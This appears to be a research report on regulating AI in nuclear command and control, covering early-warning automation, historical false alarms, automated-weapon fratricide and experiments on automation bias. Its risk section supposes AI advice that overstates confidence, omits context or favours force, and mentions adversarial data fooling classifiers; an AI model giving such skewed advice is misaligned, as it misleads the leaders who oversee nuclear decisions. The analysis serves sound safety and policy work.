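# Evidence-Based Regulation of AI in Nuclear Command, Control and Deterrence

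## Where AI enters nuclear command and control

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, sensors, computers and communication links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit the order. Each of the nine nuclear-armed states has some version of NC3. The United States has used computers in its version since the 1950s. The newer questions are what happens when states add artificial intelligence to NC3 and what rules governments should set for its use.

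A nuclear command and control system must ensure that weapons always work when the legitimate authority orders their use and never work otherwise. American doctrine calls the first requirement positive control and the second negative control. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, treats the pair as the principle underlying all of US NC3. Most measures that strengthen one kind of control weaken the other. This conflict is known as the always/never dilemma, and AI does not remove it. For example, an electronic lock on a warhead stops a rogue officer from using it, but adds a part that can fail when a valid order comes. Letting a submarine captain fire without a code from the capital makes retaliation more certain if the capital is destroyed, but also makes an unauthorised launch easier.

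### From sensor to launch order

The United States publishes far more about its nuclear command than China or India does, so the American chain makes the best worked example.

When a missile rises from a silo in Russia, infrared satellites detect the heat of its engine, and some minutes later large radars in Alaska, Greenland and northern England detect the missile itself. Software has long done the first sorting of these signals. The early radars filtered cluttered returns automatically because unaided operators could not, and by the 1970s US warning satellites matched heat signatures by machine to tell a missile plume from the background. AI would extend this automation. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an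 object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the signatures of known missiles, or spot a sensor that has started to give odd readings. That last use matters because technical failures have caused several false alarms.

Next comes attack assessment, the judgement whether the signal is really an attack. Human operators make it, working from what the machines give them. US practice demands agreement between independent kinds of sensor, a requirement with the ungainly name of dual phenomenology, and some simple arithmetic shows why. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is under way at a given moment, *h* the chance that a sensor reports a real attack, and *f* the chance that it reports one when there is none. The probability that an alarm is genuine is then

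*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If, to use invented figures, *p* is one in a million, *h* is 99 percent and *f* is one in ten thousand, only about 1 percent of a single sensor's alarms are genuine, because attacks are so rare. If two independent sensors must agree, about 99 percent of alarms are genuine. But the system then does worse on the "always" side, because the chance of missing a real attack rises from 1 percent to 2 percent.

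The 99 percent figure depends on the two channels being independent. If a tenth of the false alarms come from a fault that affects both channels at once, the figure drops to about 9 percent. Proposals to use AI to fuse satellite, radar and intelligence data into one picture raise this risk. The fused picture may well be more accurate on an ordinary day, but an error in the shared model could make both channels wrong at the same time. Hays raises a related concern, that automated speed could bypass the sensors needed to corroborate a first indication.

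If the warning holds up, a series of scripted conferences begins over secure lines, connecting the president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the Pentagon's command center and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces. Participants first assess the warning data, then coordinate a response, and finally oversee the sending of an order. An intercontinental missile leaves 15 to 30 minutes for all of this, and a submarine-launched or hypersonic one may leave only a few. Hays argues that well-designed AI could make the warning data clearer, leaving time for longer conferences with more people. It could also sort and rank the information that command centers receive, which he rates as a medium risk because the ranking affects how leaders see the situation.

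The decision to use nuclear weapons belongs to the president alone. A military aide carries the briefcase with the war plans. The president proves his identity with codes from a card that he keeps on or near him, then picks from prepared options or from ones that STRATCOM has adapted to the crisis. Washington is deliberately vague about whether it would fire on warning, after the first detonations, or only once the attack was over. At this step, AI could simulate an adversary's reactions or recommend options. In ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the National Security Council, says AI might, for example, flag that another weapon has already destroyed a target, or that a target matters little for the president's political objective.

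Once the president has chosen, the command center and STRATCOM turn the choice into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted code. It goes out by several routes at once, including hardened satellites and aircraft with long trailing antennas, whose very low frequency signals reach submerged submarines. Machines already encrypt and transmit the message. AI could reroute traffic around jamming or a cyberattack faster than any operator. Hays warns that a network that reconfigures itself might cut out a key decision-maker, and so shift authority without anyone having chosen to.

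Crews carry out the order in the last stage. Two people must independently confirm the message and act on it, and no single person knows enough to complete the critical steps alone. Most US weapons also have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that stay shut until the right code arrives. Unlike bombers, missiles can't turn back. AI might help with authentication and spotting tampering. But designers meant the locks to slow the process and leave room for a final human check, so software tuned for speed works against that purpose.

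### Three kinds of automation

The word "AI" covers too much in this debate. At least three technologies are in play, and they fail in different ways.

Rule-based automation follows instructions that people wrote, such as raising an alarm when a heat source reaches a certain brightness and moves in a certain way. Engineers can read the rules, but the rules can fail in situations the engineers did not foresee. In 1983, for example, sunlight on clouds set off an alarm that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged to be false.

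A machine learning system infers from examples how to classify sensor data. Nobody can simply read the rules it has learned, so testers have to measure its errors. Missile warning is a difficult application because there has never been a large nuclear attack to use as an example. Developers have to rely on test flights, space launches and simulations, and an adversary can try to corrupt the training data or build something that doesn't resemble anything in it.

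A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on text that answers questions and recommends actions in words. In nuclear command and control, it informs judgements that often have no right answer to score its advice against. Shanahan (2025), a US Air Force lieutenant general, judged such models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He was writing about the models of September 2025. Newer ones may well be less brittle, but their advice is still difficult to score.

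Evidence about one of these technologies is weak evidence about the others. Cold War false alarms are mostly evidence about written rules, faulty hardware and the people around them. An LLM's escalation in a simulated crisis can't be used to estimate the error rate of a classifier that analyzes infrared images, and a classifier's accuracy doesn't justify letting an LLM brief a president. Evidence about people probably generalizes best, since an officer can trust any of the three too much. But it should be applied with some caution, because a flashing alarm and a fluent page of reasoning may persuade people in different ways.

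### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussions of control over these systems use three phrases. A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until that human authorises the action. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself unless the supervising human stops it. A human is out of the loop when the system acts without any human involvement. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, traces the wording of the first phrase to a 2012 Defense Department definition concerning weapons that select and engage targets.

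Because of that origin, phrases such as "human in the loop" suit a drone or a gun turret better than a chain with six steps and hundreds of people in it. Vaddi imagines a president approving one strike option, after which autonomous systems already in the region hit their separate targets. A human is in the loop for the first decision, but arguably not for each strike. He adds that no US nuclear delivery system has such autonomy now. The opposite problem arises earlier in the chain, where a president may give the order in person but base it on a picture of the situation assembled by software.

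Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says in the same interview that people misstate US policy as "no AI in NC3", which he calls "profoundly wrong". He says the restriction covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, and he expects AI to be hugely useful in early warning. Most nuclear-armed states have now promised some form of human control, and the US promise also covers actions critical to "informing" the president. But the Arms Control Association notes that states have not agreed on definitions or guidelines for how AI may be used in nuclear operations.

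### What states have adopted

In June 2026 the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026), a US defence publication, that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as on NC3 cybersecurity, but the department was concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. This fits Hays's January finding that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into NC3's critical decision points.

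Salem reports in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* that Adm. Richard Correll, who commands STRATCOM, said the Pentagon is modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems at the same time. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*, he predicts a "profound, possibly existential advantage" for the nation that first harnesses AI responsibly for sensing, planning and command. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, also from June 2026, argues from government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements that AI is entering "left of launch" systems, which predict an enemy launch and identify what the United States could disable beforehand. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in September for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats.

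These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A commander's speech is evidence of ambition but not much evidence of what crews use today, and much of what The New Republic describes concerns systems adjacent to the nuclear command chain. Shanahan distinguished direct from indirect integration: he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, but thought its arrival in neighbouring systems "all but certain". His first claim still holds for the launch decision itself, but it is too strong if early warning counts as part of NC3, as the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review says it does, because the Northrop Grumman software was meant for missile warning.

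China publishes much less, so *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, relies on technical, media and industry reports to list AI functions in Chinese radars, early-warning platforms, bombers and missile guidance. Saalman is more tentative about nuclear command. She writes that orders would most likely go directly from the Central Military Commission, the top military authority, to the launch units, and that AI would "ostensibly" help the missile force sift data and pass on warnings. This is a reasonable inference, but it is much weaker evidence than documentation of such a system would be.

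Russia is even harder to judge. The Arms Control Association's entry on it consists of policy statements and names no fielded AI system. The examples that come up in discussion, Perimeter and Poseidon, are not evidence of modern AI in the Russian chain of command. Perimeter is the Soviet system for retaliating after a strike has destroyed the leadership. Poseidon is an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, and McGuire says its potential for accidental use has concerned US officials.

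Secrecy limits the public evidence on AI in NC3. Vaddi calls the integration of AI into each country's military "a well-kept secret". Even the comparatively open United States classifies the directives on how it certifies NC3 systems and releases no details of its modern warhead locks. By Shanahan's count, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, not counting the conventional networks that feed them. The public list of nuclear AI projects is therefore incomplete, perhaps badly so. It may also include software that doesn't work, since a contractor's announcement describes only what the software should do.

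### How AI could raise the risk, and lower it

There are five main paths by which AI could make nuclear use more likely.

- Software reports an attack that is not happening, because of a fault, an unfamiliar phenomenon or an enemy's deception.
- Advice to leaders is skewed. A model might leave out political context, overstate its confidence or favour force, and an early error can pass through several connected systems before it reaches anyone who could catch it.
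- People rely on the machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, which psychologists call automation bias. Time pressure makes this worse, and Shanahan adds that leaders may not even know that AI shaped the intelligence in front of them.
- A state lets a machine launch, or sets up a process so fast that human approval becomes a formality.
- AI makes it easier to find submarines and mobile launchers, the weapons a state counts on to survive a first strike and retaliate. A government that fears losing them has a reason to fire early, even if its own NC3 contains no AI at all.

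The possible benefits come from much the same uses. Better filtering would reduce false alarms, and faster analysis could leave more time to think. Communications that can survive an attack would reduce the pressure to launch before contact is lost. Shanahan also mentions arms-control verification and warhead safety.

Some AI capabilities can benefit one state while threatening another. A 2018 Tsinghua University report, summarised by Saalman, argued that better reconnaissance could steady relations between rivals who mistrust each other by giving their leaders more credible information. Vaddi suggests that a conventional weapon able to loiter near a mobile missile launcher and strike it promptly could let the United States stop reserving a nuclear warhead for that target, and might one day allow a smaller arsenal. The state that owns the launcher would see the same weapon as a threat to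 its deterrent.

Shanahan thinks the risks of much faster decisions or less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits. Hays sorts uses into high, medium and low risk, with machine-executed strikes at the top and predictive maintenance near the bottom, and labels the levels "illustrative". Both assessments are informed judgements that are not based on measured rates.

### Rules for an event that has never happened

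Aviation regulators can count crashes, but nuclear regulators have no equivalent events to count because no state has ever launched a nuclear weapon on a false warning. The absence of such launches is only limited evidence of safety. If the chance of one were a constant 5 percent a year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of going sixty years without one. Simulation does not make up for the missing data. Shanahan argues that no current model can capture the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are crucial but insufficient. He concludes that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle, the idea that one should guard against a grave harm before anyone has proved it likely.

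But precaution alone isn't enough to determine which rule to write, because refusing a technology also carries risks. Calibrating a rule to the evidence means asking, for each function, how bad and how reversible an error would be, what kind of evidence is relevant, and what benefits the rule would give up. Testers can measure false missile tracks, at least against known launches, so a government can set a performance-based rule, which specifies the result the software must reach but not how to reach it. Nobody can measure how good a machine's advice would be in a president's first nuclear crisis, so a prescriptive rule, which fixes the design or the procedure, makes more sense there. A ban on automated launch can be justified with fairly limited evidence, because an error would be irreversible and a state whose forces can survive an attack gains little from the automation. A ban on machine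 learning in early warning would need considerably more evidence, because it might prevent a real reduction in false alarms.

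## The record of false alarms and automated weapons

Warning systems have produced many false alarms of nuclear attack. Declassified documents let historians follow several of them almost minute by minute. Armed forces have also used automated weapons in conventional combat, where mistakes have killed people. These cases are the closest thing to field evidence on what people do when a machine reports an attack. The documents only partly support the usual conclusion that human judgement prevented disaster.

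### Four nuclear false alarms

The earliest well-documented false alarm occurred on 5 October 1960, when the US Air Force's early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the moon that registered as a possible missile attack. The station had begun operating five days earlier. A radar pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return, but only about three hundredths of a second for a missile at the edge of the radar's 3,000-mile range. The moon's echo can therefore look like a later pulse returning from a much closer object. According to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a 1975 study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, the system predicted no impact points. Both NORAD, the US-Canadian command responsible for warning, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the US bombers and land-based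 missiles, treated the alarm as false. Engineers later improved the filtering.

Retellings have added many details. In *The Moon and Nuclear War*, Wright (2015) writes that the radar signalled a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty. A press article from about a year after the incident, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, describes a signal of a single missile. In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a NORAD commander named Slemon calls off the alert on learning that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the United Nations. That would have been a sensible reason for doubt and may have played a part, but the 1975 study is the best source of the four, and its explanation is that impact points were missing. How long the judgement took is unclear.

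On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning display at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, and on screens at SAC and the Pentagon's command center. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the data were false. A duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, an emergency call among senior officers. The next level of conference brings in the president.

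Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the false alarm to President Carter in a document enclosed with a White House memo (Odom, 1979, in *NORAD False Alarm*). Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon spotted inconsistencies within 60 seconds because some sensors fed their command posts directly. The warning satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. The conference judged the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), an account based on declassified records, reports that ten fighters still took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

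Software that simulated an attack was testing NORAD's computers when its output somehow crossed into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be replicated. Press reports based on Pentagon briefings said that a staff member had loaded the wrong tape, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion. The Air Force moved software testing to a separate site at a cost of $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO.

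The false alarms of June 1980 began with messages that NORAD constantly sent to other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed and began replacing some zeros with twos, so "000" became "002" or "200". GAO found that the software did too little to check outgoing warnings against what NORAD had received.

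On 28 May, screens at two command posts briefly showed thousands of missiles, and staff dismissed it as a random fault. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. By one account, SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Two minutes after the first warning, SAC's duty controller nevertheless ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down. Then SAC's screens showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and a few minutes later the fault reached the Pentagon's screens. At one point a display listed 220 missiles as already landed.

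Senate investigators later found that every command post was convinced by then that the data were false. NORAD had also judged the data false at 2:40, a minute after the first conference call began. But nine minutes later the Pentagon duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false figure, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile.

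Another false warning came on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same computers to find the fault. SAC crews started their engines a second time. NORAD formally reported within about four minutes that there was no attack, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same afternoon, puts the response below that level and is more likely to be right.

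Sources disagree on the date of one of the best-known stories from these months. Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staff member, wrote that William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. The all-clear came a minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president. The National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The numbers fit June better, since SAC's screens went from 200 to 2,020 that night, but Gates blamed an exercise tape, which was the cause of the November alarm. Kimball also writes that US bombers and missiles went on full alert in November 1979, but Brown wrote in his memo that they did not.

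The best-known false alarm, the Soviet one of 26 September 1983, is also the least documented. Sunlight reflecting off clouds caused satellites to report five US missile launches. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes how a siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch", and the system gave its report the highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the watch officer responsible for alerting the leadership, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He later described "a funny feeling in my gut" and put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He also reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he reported a malfunction.

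This account rests largely on what Petrov said years afterwards, and historians have no Soviet equivalent of Brown's memo to compare it with. Petrov's job was to report, and he had no authority to launch. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and act on it while Soviet radars detected nothing. His report would have made a launch more likely, but nobody can say by how much. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) therefore overstates his role when it repeats the common claim that only a doubting officer stopped the Soviets from launching.

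### What the doubters had to go on

In each American case, people doubted the alarm because they could compare it with other information. At Thule, the warning lacked impact points. In 1979 and 1980, officers could check the display against working satellites and radars that had detected nothing. Petrov had the least information to check his warning against, because ground-based radars cannot detect a missile until it rises above their horizon, many minutes after launch. The outcome in his case also depended most on one person's temperament. Requiring a human to review every warning therefore adds little protection unless the reviewer also has a separate source of information.

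Brown drew a more reassuring conclusion, telling Carter that the 1979 alarm had shown "a system design that places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". The six-minute verdict is good evidence for that, but Brown was defending his own department, and in the same memo he suggested points to stress to Congress and the press. The following June he was more guarded, warning Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert and reporting that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests.

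People also caused some of the trouble. Engineers had connected test software to a live warning system, which produced the November alarm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) records that four months later, during a test at a radar site that was not yet operational, a simulated target was mistaken for a real one. Designers had chosen a test message that looked like a warning of war. The SAC alert of 6 June is hard to excuse because NORAD already knew that the system was producing false numbers. Crews were following a checklist written on the assumption that an attack could come at any minute. The best defence of the procedure is that starting engines is reversible, but an adversary who noticed bombers getting ready would not have known that a faulty chip had caused the alert.

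According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals for organisational failures. He also argues that the same alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious dispute with Moscow. The second argument is reasonable but speculative. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also ended safely.

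Time mattered as much as judgement. On 3 October 1979 the Pentagon called Odom at four in the morning about a missile apparently launched from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The object was a spent rocket body falling out of orbit. Five weeks later the conference needed up to six minutes to dismiss the simulated attack, which also involved submarine-launched missiles. Even that creditable performance might have come too late if only Odom's four or five minutes had been available.

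A second channel is also less useful when nobody can explain why the two disagree. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, Bowsher (1985), the head of GAO, told Congress that NORAD's computers and those at the other command centers processed data differently, so identical inputs could produce different assessments. The Air Force had recognised the problem in 1980, but about half the differences remained. An officer who saw different assessments on two screens could not be sure whether a sensor had failed or the software differed.

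### Automated weapons in combat

In the recorded nuclear false alarms, the people in charge judged correctly, but operators of conventional air defences have made fatal mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews operating the Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crews were in the loop, but they believed incorrect signals from the automated radar system. Army investigators, whose findings Horowitz and colleagues summarise, found a culture of "trusting the system without question" throughout the Patriot community and considered automation bias a factor in both shootdowns. The Army has since trained operators on such scenarios.

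These deaths are strong evidence that human authorisation can fail as a safeguard, but weaker evidence of how often it fails. In the same weeks, Patriot crews also engaged real Iraqi missiles, and they were right to trust the machine then. Experiments on automation bias are a better guide to its size because they can compare people who had a machine's advice with people who did not.

On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nonetheless reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them, and the captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, attributed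 much of the error to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack.

The crew of the Vincennes misread or misremembered the computer's accurate data in the middle of a battle, rather than deciding to reject it. One operator also seems to have picked up the signal of a military aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas and connected it with the airliner. The crew never formed an accurate picture from the data, so its accuracy did not protect Flight 655.

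Telling Patriot crews to be more sceptical might have saved three lives. The same instruction could have made things worse on the Vincennes, where the crew needed to give more weight to the recorded altitude and less to what their shipmates were calling out. In both cases, a routine check of the track against a second kind of evidence before firing, if time allowed, would have been more likely to help than a general attitude of trust or distrust.

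Neither system resembled current AI. The largest recent use of AI decision support was in the 2026 war against Iran, where US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System. The software combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and helps staff match them with weapons. Commanders remain responsible for approving strikes.

Maven's use in a major war is good evidence that a military will rely on AI decision support under pressure, which makes it harder to dismiss the technology as a laboratory demonstration. It is poor evidence of whether the software improved anyone's judgement. Assessing that would require a count of the targets Maven proposed, how many the staff rejected and how many proved wrong, along with a comparison against staff working without it. Without such figures, neither a well-aimed strike nor a disastrous one can be attributed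 to the software, because either could have resulted from the underlying intelligence or the decision of the officer who approved it. Users in a conventional campaign also get regular feedback because they can inspect what they hit, whereas an officer judging a nuclear warning has normally never seen a real one.

### Which cases reach the record

A false alarm becomes a famous near miss only if someone rejected it in time and the public later heard about it. The first condition badly distorts the record, because a nuclear false alarm that nobody rejected would have ended in a nuclear strike. Every nuclear near miss on the list therefore ends with a rejection, whether officers would reject 90 percent of convincing false alarms or 99.99 percent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* argues that the checks must be "pretty good" because there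 have been many incidents and no war, though it adds that they are not foolproof. A run of successes is some statistical evidence for this, but a large number of incidents is also a sign of how often the system needs its last safeguard. The conventional cases have the opposite bias, since Patriot and the Vincennes are well known because people died.

The second condition depends on archives and luck. The November 1979 alarm leaked to the press within days, but the public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 event until decades later. Nearly all the detailed evidence is American. The exception is one Soviet case, which depends on a retired officer's willingness to talk, and historians have nothing comparable for China, India or Pakistan. Even NORAD's own count was incomplete. Its officers told Senate investigators that computers or communications equipment sent false information two or three times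 a year, but nobody had recorded these events before June 1980.

GAO lists five threat assessment conferences in the eight months from October 1979 to June 1980. Faults in NORAD's own computers caused three, and the falling rocket body caused another. The fifth, in March 1980, concerned real missiles. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that the Soviets had launched them from the Kuril Islands and that the possible track of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In 1979 and 1980, command centers also held 1,500 to 2,000 lower-level conferences a year on missile launches and other detections, and rated fewer than 100 a year as potential threats to North America.

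The best-supported finding is that false alarms recur, and from new causes. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes how a computer mistake in another radar system set off an earlier conference, which ended after seven minutes. Engineers fixed the moon echoes, the test software and the chip, and each repair probably kept that fault from recurring. But GAO concluded that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions", and Bowsher told Congress four years later that false events had not stopped. This is a fairly strong argument for regulators to require separate sensors and enough time to consult them, because both help against unforeseen faults.

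This record doesn't give an error rate for AI-assisted warning. The old rule-based systems often made obviously absurd mistakes, such as reporting missiles that had already landed without exploding. A machine-learning system could report a false attack with a plausible number of missiles on consistent tracks. Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2019 that false data designed to fool a neural network can make it misidentify something with high confidence. A machine-learning system might also be wrong far less often, but the Cold War cases don't show whether fewer errors would outweigh more believable ones.

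They do show that one of the benefits claimed for AI is limited. A classifier trained on enough examples of sunlit cloud might have suppressed the alarm that Petrov faced, and a similar one might have recognised the moon. Neither would have helped in November 1979 or June 1980, because those alarms came from test software and a communications device rather than from misread sensor data. Developers who measured only how well the software classified sensor data would have missed these faults.

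## Experiments on people who receive advice from machines

A human in the loop protects against a machine's mistakes only if that human can tell good advice from bad. Some simple algebra shows how demanding this is. Suppose a machine gives yes-or-no judgements and is wrong with probability *e*. A reviewer accepts a wrong judgement with probability *w* and rejects a right one with probability *r*. The machine and the reviewer together are then wrong with probability

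*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*.

The machine alone is wrong with probability *e*, so the reviewer helps only if (1 − *e*)*r* is smaller than *e*(1 − *w*). Suppose, again with invented figures, that the machine errs once in a hundred judgements and the reviewer catches nine out of ten of its errors. If the reviewer also rejects more than about one in 110 of the machine's correct judgements, the machine would have done better alone. A reviewer who can't tell right judgements from wrong ones, and so rejects both equally often, helps only when the machine is wrong more than half the time.

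The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but in a launch decision some are worse than others. A state whose forces can survive an attack might accept a reviewer who doubts many genuine warnings, though it would still need to know both *w* and *r*. A high *w* indicates automation bias, while a high *r* indicates algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's output even though it is more reliable than the alternative. Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which people act on wrong output such as a false report of an attack, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the machine raised no alarm.

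### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how people use advice by asking them to decide from a picture whether a military aircraft was friendly or hostile, a task that anyone can learn. The answer depended on the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Participants began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then completed ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, in which they had ten or seven seconds to answer and the pictures hid some features partly or completely.

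In each test round, the participant first identified the aircraft without help, and then a supposed team member offered an identification. The survey described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description. The participant could then keep the first answer or switch. In about one round in nine, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood.

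Polling firms ran this test in 2022 with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the rate varied with their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that it was 20 percent among people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent among those with a modest background, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding.

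A little knowledge of AI may therefore go with more over-reliance, but the curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It counts switches towards good advice as well as bad. It also has little data at the top end, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Horowitz and Kahn could not randomly assign people a background in AI, so something else about these people may explain the difference. The results for participants who had done badly during practice are more telling. Among those with little AI background, about half of the switches that followed an algorithm's advice were improvements, which is what blind switching would produce when the advice is right half the time. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 percent were improvements.

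Calling all of this bias is also questionable. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and tossing a coin would have given 2.5 on average. Someone who is guessing has good reason to switch after hearing from an adviser said to have been extensively tested.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compares the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

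| Measure | Cadets | Civilians | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, descriptive tables | 0.14 | 0.23 | Switches in all rounds with advice, whether from AI or a human, right or wrong |
| Switching, comparison of advisers | 0.065 | 0.116 | Switches on a base that the paper does not define |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% | Includes rounds in which the advice was right |
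| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% | Estimates adjusted for age, sex, practice score and views of AI |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, share of all easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% | Apparently includes people who were already right |

The second pair is about half the first in both groups. Including the rounds without advice would lower the first pair only slightly, so the second presumably leaves out some switches or some rounds. It can still be used for comparisons within the study. On that measure, cadets switched at a rate of 0.085 when told the adviser was well tested and 0.046 when told it was still being tested. They switched at almost the same rate whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human. The civilians barely reacted to either the adviser's testing status or its type.

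The 8.3 and 18.2 percent figures are the most useful to a regulator because they measure how often people follow a machine that is wrong. The cadets did clearly better, but their raw figure of 8.3 percent is based on only 20 mistakes, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

The last row is much less informative. Kahn and colleagues label it algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But the AI was right in only about half of the cadets' 516 easier rounds, roughly 258, and the paper counts 229 cases of aversion. If all of these were rejected corrections, the cadets would have misjudged almost nine aircraft in ten on their own, after getting 77 percent right during practice. In most of these cases, the cadet had probably given the right answer the first time and kept it. The civilians, who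 got 52 percent right during practice, had more mistakes for the AI to correct, so there may be a real difference in the cadets' favour despite the near-identical percentages.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI education made the cadets better calibrated, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their own regression offers little support, because neither background in AI nor the practice score predicted who followed wrong advice once they controlled for group. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were 72 percent male, compared with 43 percent of the other group, and they all attended one American academy, while the other group lived in nine countries. The cadets also earned a small course credit for taking part, and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The cadets responded to descriptions of how well the adviser had been tested, even though the "well-tested"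 adviser in this experiment was wrong just as often as the other one. People who respond sensibly to an honest statement about reliability will also respond to a contractor's exaggeration.

### When the machine is usually right

Participants in these two surveys could not get used to a reliable machine, because the advice was wrong about half the time and nobody told them how they were doing. A warning system fielded by a state would be right on almost every ordinary day, and people check least under those conditions. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), which Kahn and colleagues cite, reports that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

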